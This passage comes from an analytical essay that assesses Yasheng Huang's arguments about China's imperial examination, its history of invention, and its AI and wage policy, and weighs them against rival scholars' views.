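The Tang (618–907) presents a similar problem. Huang regards it as a time when China balanced scale and scope well, but it falls within the first decline in his own count. The thousand-year peak also includes more than four centuries of unified empire under the Qin and Han, so unity alone did not stop invention.

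It is also hard to separate the effects of the keju from those of reunification, because the Sui introduced the examination in 587 and completed reunification in 589. The examination was small for its first few centuries, and its syllabus became very narrow only after the Song. An early fall in inventiveness therefore looks more like an effect of political unity than of the examination. The examination is a much more plausible cause of the second decline, which began in the thirteenth century.

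Kuo also suggested that war may have driven invention in the divided centuries. Huang accepted the correlation but argued that war creates a demand for weapons without supplying the ideas. He noted that the tenth-century Five Dynasties period was also violent and divided but shows no burst of invention. However, the period lasted only 53 years, and he called this argument his weaker defence. He plans to separate military from civilian inventions, which would be a better test.

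A complete record would probably strengthen Huang's case by making the early centuries look even more inventive. More early texts than late ones have been lost, partly because the spread of printing under the Song helped later texts survive. But Needham was particularly interested in what China did first, so later improvements to a device were less likely to enter his volumes, which tilts the count towards early periods. Huang generally replies to doubts about the database by saying that his critics should produce their own data. That is partly fair, but a critic can find a bias in a source without having a better one.

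### Rival explanations

Reviewers have mostly admired the book's ambition but questioned its scope. Taipei Times (2024) called its historical assessment "ambitious, if sometimes overly so". In *How China Uses Social Homogeneity to Build Autocracy*, Yousuf and Garodia expect scholars to object that the book sacrifices depth for breadth, a risk they say Huang acknowledges. Kuo suggested that geography came first, because the open North China Plain favoured a large state, which then needed something like the keju. Huang agreed that geography might explain China's size but not its uniformity, since India and the United States are also large but far more diverse.

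Korea is harder for Huang to explain. It ran examinations on the Chinese model for more than nine centuries, until 1894, yet South Korea became a democracy. Huang answers that South Korea and Taiwan had independent churches and social groups that weakened the autocratic legacy. This is plausible, but it means that later events can undo much of the examinations' effect.

The economist Justin Yifu Lin had already blamed the examination in a 1995 paper, as Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* points out. Lin argued that premodern inventions came from the experience of farmers and craftsmen, so the country with the most people had the most inventions. Europe pulled ahead when it turned to mathematics and controlled experiments, which the examination gave talented Chinese no reason to learn. Lin therefore dates China's decline about a thousand years later than Huang does.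 The total number of inventions, rather than the number per person, would help to decide between the two theories, because Lin's implies that the total should have kept rising with the population.

Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the Yangzi delta, the richest part of China, was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century, and that England then escaped its shortage of land through accessible coal and its American colonies. If he is right, the examination system, founded in 587, is a poor explanation for when China fell behind. Later estimates by Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li put China behind earlier than Pomeranz did, with a gap by 1750 too large for regional differences to explain. Even so, a clear European lead came more than eleven centuries after the first examination. But coal and colonies don't explain who invented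 the steam engine, and Huang's emphasis on competing ideas is more helpful there.

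## How he came to write about Chinese technology and AI

Huang wrote about modern industry before he began counting ancient inventions. In 2002 he published a paper comparing China's industrial policy for cars with Korea's, and between 2009 and 2011 he wrote about Chinese science with Fiona Murray, a scholar of innovation at MIT Sloan. His CV then lists two co-authored books for Chinese readers: *MIT and Innovations: Lessons for China* (2015) and *Open Innovations and Chinese Economy* (2016). He studied Chinese venture capital in 2017, and in 2019 he did fieldwork on factory robots for Work of the Future, an MIT project on technology and jobs. In 2022 he and Meicen Sun, one of his co-authors on the Needham book, wrote a chapter on digital manufacturing for an Asian Development Bank volume.

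In his work on technology, Huang was still asking who gets money and what the state lets them do with it. In November 2012 MIT Technology Review published his article "China's Innovation Success Depends on Political Changes". American policy circles took more interest in his work on technology as the subject became a larger part of the quarrel between Washington and Beijing. The Hoover task force on semiconductors was one sign of that interest, and in March 2024 he spoke on the US–China innovation race at CERAWeek, an energy conference in Houston.

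### What he expected in 2018

Huang made his clearest early statement on AI in a December 2018 interview in *China vs. the US* (Knight, 2018). He said there was "no doubt" that China was "surging ahead" in AI and big data. He said both suited the government's political aims, such as its "social credit" schemes for rating people's trustworthiness, and developers could "plunge ahead without privacy complaints". He expected progress in any field that needed a lot of capital and matched official goals, such as quantum computing and perhaps microchips. But he also said that Chinese manufacturers depended heavily on the United States, Japan and South Korea for key components, and that the government was not naturally inclined to support private business.

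The optimism was common then. China's share of the world's equity investment in AI reached 48% in 2017, the year Beijing issued its national AI plan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Yet the next big advance, the large language model, came from the United States. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Chinese commentators asked why five years of state planning had not produced anything like it, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts. Many Chinese labs began by building on Llama, which Meta had made freely available. Weak privacy rules help companies that train systems on faces or payment records, but they matter less for models that learn mostly from public text. By January 2023 Huang was discussing China's "lackluster technological innovation" with the economist Tyler Cowen on the podcast episode *Yasheng Huang on the Development of the Chinese State (Ep. 173)* (Cowen,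 2023).

China has since become a close second. Chen Qingqing (2026) reported in *From Fields Medal to AI breakthroughs* that the start-up Moonshot AI drew worldwide attention in July 2026 with Kimi K3, an open-source model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that month still called Kimi "pre-Mythos", meaning it could not match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A Fudan University summary of one Chinese scholar's argument also acknowledges that Chinese models trail the most advanced American ones.

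Huang's point about components has held up best. According to McMahon in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, the first meaningful deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China only in the summer of 2026, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000. Chinese developers still want the foreign chips, even though they have found ways to work with less, which is a theme of Asia Society's report on Shanghai's annual AI conference, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

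### Crediting the examination for AI

In August 2026 Huang traced China's progress to a much older source, the keju examination. In his essay *Who Was the Most Consequential Emperor in Chinese History?*, which also ran in the magazine ThinkChina, he nominates the examination's founder, Yang Jian. He notes that China had about 1.2 years of unified rule for every year of division between 221 BCE and 581 CE, and 17.8 between 581 and 1911. He also traces the country's AI capabilities and Math Olympiad trophies to the examination. In a passage quoted by MIT Sloan, he writes that readers can "credit, or blame" Yang Jian for much of this.

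This is hard to defend as a causal claim. The keju mainly tested Confucian texts and essay writing. Russia and Hungary have long done well at the Olympiad without that tradition, although South Korea and Vietnam, which had Confucian examinations, do well too. The timing is a bigger problem for the claim about AI, because China had the same 1,300 years of examinations behind it in January 2023, when Huang was explaining why its innovation was disappointing.

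A narrower version of this argument fits his book better. Years of examination practice may produce people who are very good at solving problems set by others. Much of the work of catching up in AI is like this, because the leading lab has already shown what is possible. Maths Olympiad results don't settle the matter. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote became the first AI to get a perfect score, according to Richard Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026), but Google DeepMind and OpenAI had reached gold-medal level a year earlier.

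Original mathematics is a better test. That same month, Wang Hong and Deng Yu won Fields Medals, which the state-run Global Times called a first for Chinese mathematicians. Both studied at Peking University and took their doctorates in the United States. That supports Huang's argument that modern China has drawn much of its intellectual diversity from abroad.

### Wages before AI

Huang's other recent writing is less favorable to the technology drive. "China's top priority should be wages, not AI" appears among his press items at MIT, but a South China Morning Post columnist wrote it and cited him, as a Ukrainian summary shows (InternetUA's *Оглядач закликав Китай зосередитися на зарплатах, а не на перегонах ШІ* (2026)). The columnist ranked wages above AI, using Huang's argument that low wages underpin Chinese manufacturing. Rising wages usually push textile mills to poorer places as a country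 grows richer, and Huang calls China an "absolute-advantage economy" because it has kept its mills.

The columnist reported that China's nearly 300 million migrant workers earned an average of 5,075 yuan ($758) a month in 2025, 2.3% more than a year earlier. Huang's own evidence is that workers' share of manufacturing output fell from 6.3% in 1992 to 1.8% in 2010 and had recovered only to 3.3% by 2024, the second lowest of 87 countries in United Nations data. He blames the lack of independent unions, local officials who favoured capital because Beijing judged them on GDP, and leaders who never grasped Henry Ford's idea that workers are also customers. His critic Han Lianchao accepts many of these facts in *谈共产极权下的国家奴隶制与全球争霸* (2026) but thinks the diagnosis is too mild. Han sees low pay as deliberate extraction by a totalitarian state preparing for conflict.

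The figures probably exaggerate how little Chinese workers receive. They measure wages against gross output, which includes the cost of parts and materials, so wages will be a low share in a country that assembles many bought-in parts, even if it pays well. The 2010 figure may also combine wages from one group of firms with output from another. China's main wage statistics then covered about 36 million manufacturing workers in "urban units", a category that left out most private firms. Those workers earned about 31,000 yuan each, or 1.1 trillion yuan in total. That is 1.8% of the output of all larger manufacturers, which employed more than twice as many workers and produced roughly 61 trillion yuan. If this is how the figure arose, part of the fall since 1992 reflects the growth of private firms. Huang's broader claim that households get too little of China's income has better evidence, including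 the low share of consumption in GDP.

He sets out that broader claim in his 2026 essay *China’s K-shaped economy and its K-shaped Policy Regime*. The upper arm of the K is technology, including DeepSeek and Kimi, which he describes as "rattling Silicon Valley". The lower arm is property, jobs and household spending. In the first half of 2026, exports grew by 13.4% and retail sales by 1.3%. Huang rejects the idea that AI caused this split by raising productivity while destroying jobs, because neither GDP growth nor productivity has accelerated.

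He blames policy, which he measured by having several large language models score the planning agency's annual reports. The models rated the space, detail, prominence and emphasis each topic received, from 0 to 10. Production topics such as technology and infrastructure rose from 7.8 in 2014 to 9.5 in 2024, while household topics such as jobs and incomes fell from 7.5 to 6.3. Employment ranked above science and technology until 2016 and has ranked below it since. Even record youth unemployment in 2023 brought no visible increase in attention to jobs. Huang thinks this is because supporting production suits a powerful state, while shifting money to households would mean giving up some of that power.

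In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that the planning agency exists to plan industry, so its reports would naturally focus on technology. That explains a gap between the two scores but not why the gap grew. Scoring the premier's annual work report, which covers the whole government, would be a fairer test. Another reader suspected that American tariffs and export controls had pushed Beijing towards technology. Those measures may have reinforced the shift, but it began in 2016, before Donald Trump took office.

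Others see more promise in the upper arm. An article published by the IMF (2026) reports that new industries and business models grew by about 10% a year between 2016 and 2024, and criticises observers for dwelling on the old economy. But AI alone contributes only about 0.3% of GDP, according to Caixin Global's *China Must Look Beyond AI to Fix Its Deep Macroeconomic Flaws* (2026), far less than the drag from real estate. At that size AI can hardly have caused the weakness in household spending, as Huang says. But it is also too small for the national productivity figures to show what it may do later.

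Jobs, incomes and state power are what concern Huang about AI. A search for his views on AI safety or catastrophic risk found none.

### Research ties and security

Huang has been firmer in opposing restrictions on Chinese researchers. He told Knight that tighter immigration rules would be "more damaging to the US than China", because Chinese students and professors contributed to so much of the best research at MIT. He did not deny that there were spies among them, but he compared excluding Chinese researchers for that reason to banning human beings because some are criminals. He called instead for more vigilance and better controls.

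Huang helped write the MIT report *University Engagement with China: An MIT Approach*, which supports continued ties along with closer review of projects that might help the Chinese military or contribute to human rights abuses. Since 2021 he has also led the Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigns for open science and the rights of Asian American academics. In 2022 he spoke to the Justice Department, the State Department and two science agencies about the effects of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that had prosecuted several academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties. The department ended the programme that year. In a survey by the forum of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. That share is high, even though people who felt threatened were probably more likely to respond.

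The opposing case concerns both spying and legal transfers of knowledge. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens and organisations to assist state intelligence work, and its policy of "military–civil fusion" directs civilian research towards military use. A student can honestly complete an American doctorate and then take the skills to a weapons laboratory. In 2024 a committee of the US House of Representatives counted nearly 9,000 papers that had American defence or intelligence funding and co-authors at Chinese institutions. Anyone can read a published paper, but working together also passes on know-how that the paper doesn't contain.

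In 2018 Huang treated all this as "a law-and-order issue", which addresses the argument about spies but not the one about lawful transfers. The MIT report's project reviews are a better answer, because they can stop a sensitive collaboration before anyone commits a crime. Huang has the stronger case on immigration as a whole, at least in AI. Even Di Guo and Chenggang Xu, two Stanford economists who are far more pessimistic about China than he is, note that Chinese researchers make up a significant share of the leading American teams. Under broad visa limits, the United States would lose some of these researchers, perhaps to its main competitor.

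### Does political control hold China back?

In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (2026), Guo and Xu argue that a party-state can produce an isolated success such as DeepSeek, much as the Soviet Union produced Sputnik, but not the chain of inventions that an industrial revolution needs. Inventors, they say, need independent courts, private investors willing to take risks, and customers with money. They put the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%. They argue that China also lacks demand, because the state controls resources that would otherwise raise household incomes. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when they wrote, while the leading Chinese models each had between 10 million and 150 million a month.

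Their history is weaker than their economics. They write that no industrial revolution has emerged outside "advanced democratic capitalism", but very few people in Britain could vote when its factories first spread, and imperial Germany led the world in chemicals. The gap in computing power is also weak evidence about Party rule, since American export controls cause much of it. DeepSeek doesn't fit the comparison with Sputnik very well either, because its money came from High-Flyer, a private Chinese hedge fund, rather than a state programme.

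That last fact also weakens the case for crediting the state. The World Economic Forum's *Why China’s AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise* (2025) attributes the breakthroughs to years of national strategy, cooperation between government and business, and investment in talent. State-guided funds did put $184 billion into AI-related companies between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford's AI Index, but most of those years passed before China had a competitive language model. There is a stronger case that the state helped through universities and power grids than that it chose companies well.

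In Asialink's *How China achieved innovation without freedom*, the political scientist Jennifer Lind explains how control and innovation can coexist. Under what she calls "smart authoritarianism", the Party relies on subtle censorship rather than heavy repression and opens the economy selectively. This is close to Huang's own account of the reform era, in which China balanced scale and scope. He thinks Xi has since upset that balance. If he is right, Chinese AI may depend partly on talent and firms from a more open period, and the damage would take years to appear. Political control has not stopped China from staying close behind the leader in AI since 2023. While the chip restrictions last, it is difficult to judge whether control would stop China from taking the lead.

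### Can application make up for fewer breakthroughs?

Huang Ping, a public policy scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, doubts that China needs to lead in everything. In the 2025 essay translated by Sinification, he says China is weak at going "from 0 to 1" (inventing something new) and strong at going "from 1 to 10" (improving it and selling it widely). He attributes the weakness to a tradition of learning for practical use. His team spent two years interviewing researchers and companies in two of China's richest regions, and found them much less confident about the country's technology than the public was. Most placed their industries at a "medium" level.

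He therefore advises Beijing not to spend disproportionately on basic research. He recommends that state bodies buy AI products, which would give companies a reason to improve them, and that local governments back commercial projects. He also warns against trying to make everything at home, because a country that is good at selling needs open markets. In his view, rough parity with the United States would be enough.

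A strategy of following depends on someone else supplying the "1". American labs published much of the research that Chinese companies built on, but Guo and Xu expect them to share less as relations worsen, which would make following riskier. Huang Ping may have come to think so himself. In *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game' China cannot afford to lose*, Zhou (2026) reports a warning, apparently Huang Ping's, that China must overhaul its innovation system or risk a decline in national power.

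It is also unclear how good China is at applying new technology. The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo, in CSET's *The Scientists Most Needed Today*, treats DeepSeek as an example of China's historic skill at applying new technology widely. But DeepSeek became famous for building a model cheaply, which is a different skill from getting factories and hospitals to use one. Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, argued before DeepSeek's rise that China was poor at spreading new technology through its economy, citing its limited adoption of earlier information technology and a shortage of skilled workers. However, China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, which is evidence against that view.

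Concern about jobs may limit how far AI spreads in China. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson 2026) reports that on 23 October 2026 China's cabinet told local governments to be prudent about the scope and pace of AI deployment in labour-intensive industries. The government still wants AI to spread widely, but it is wary of putting people out of work when household spending is already weak. Low wages also give employers less reason to replace workers with machines. If Yasheng Huang is right that China has kept pay down for decades, the policy that helped its factories compete could now slow the use of AI that Huang Ping is counting on.
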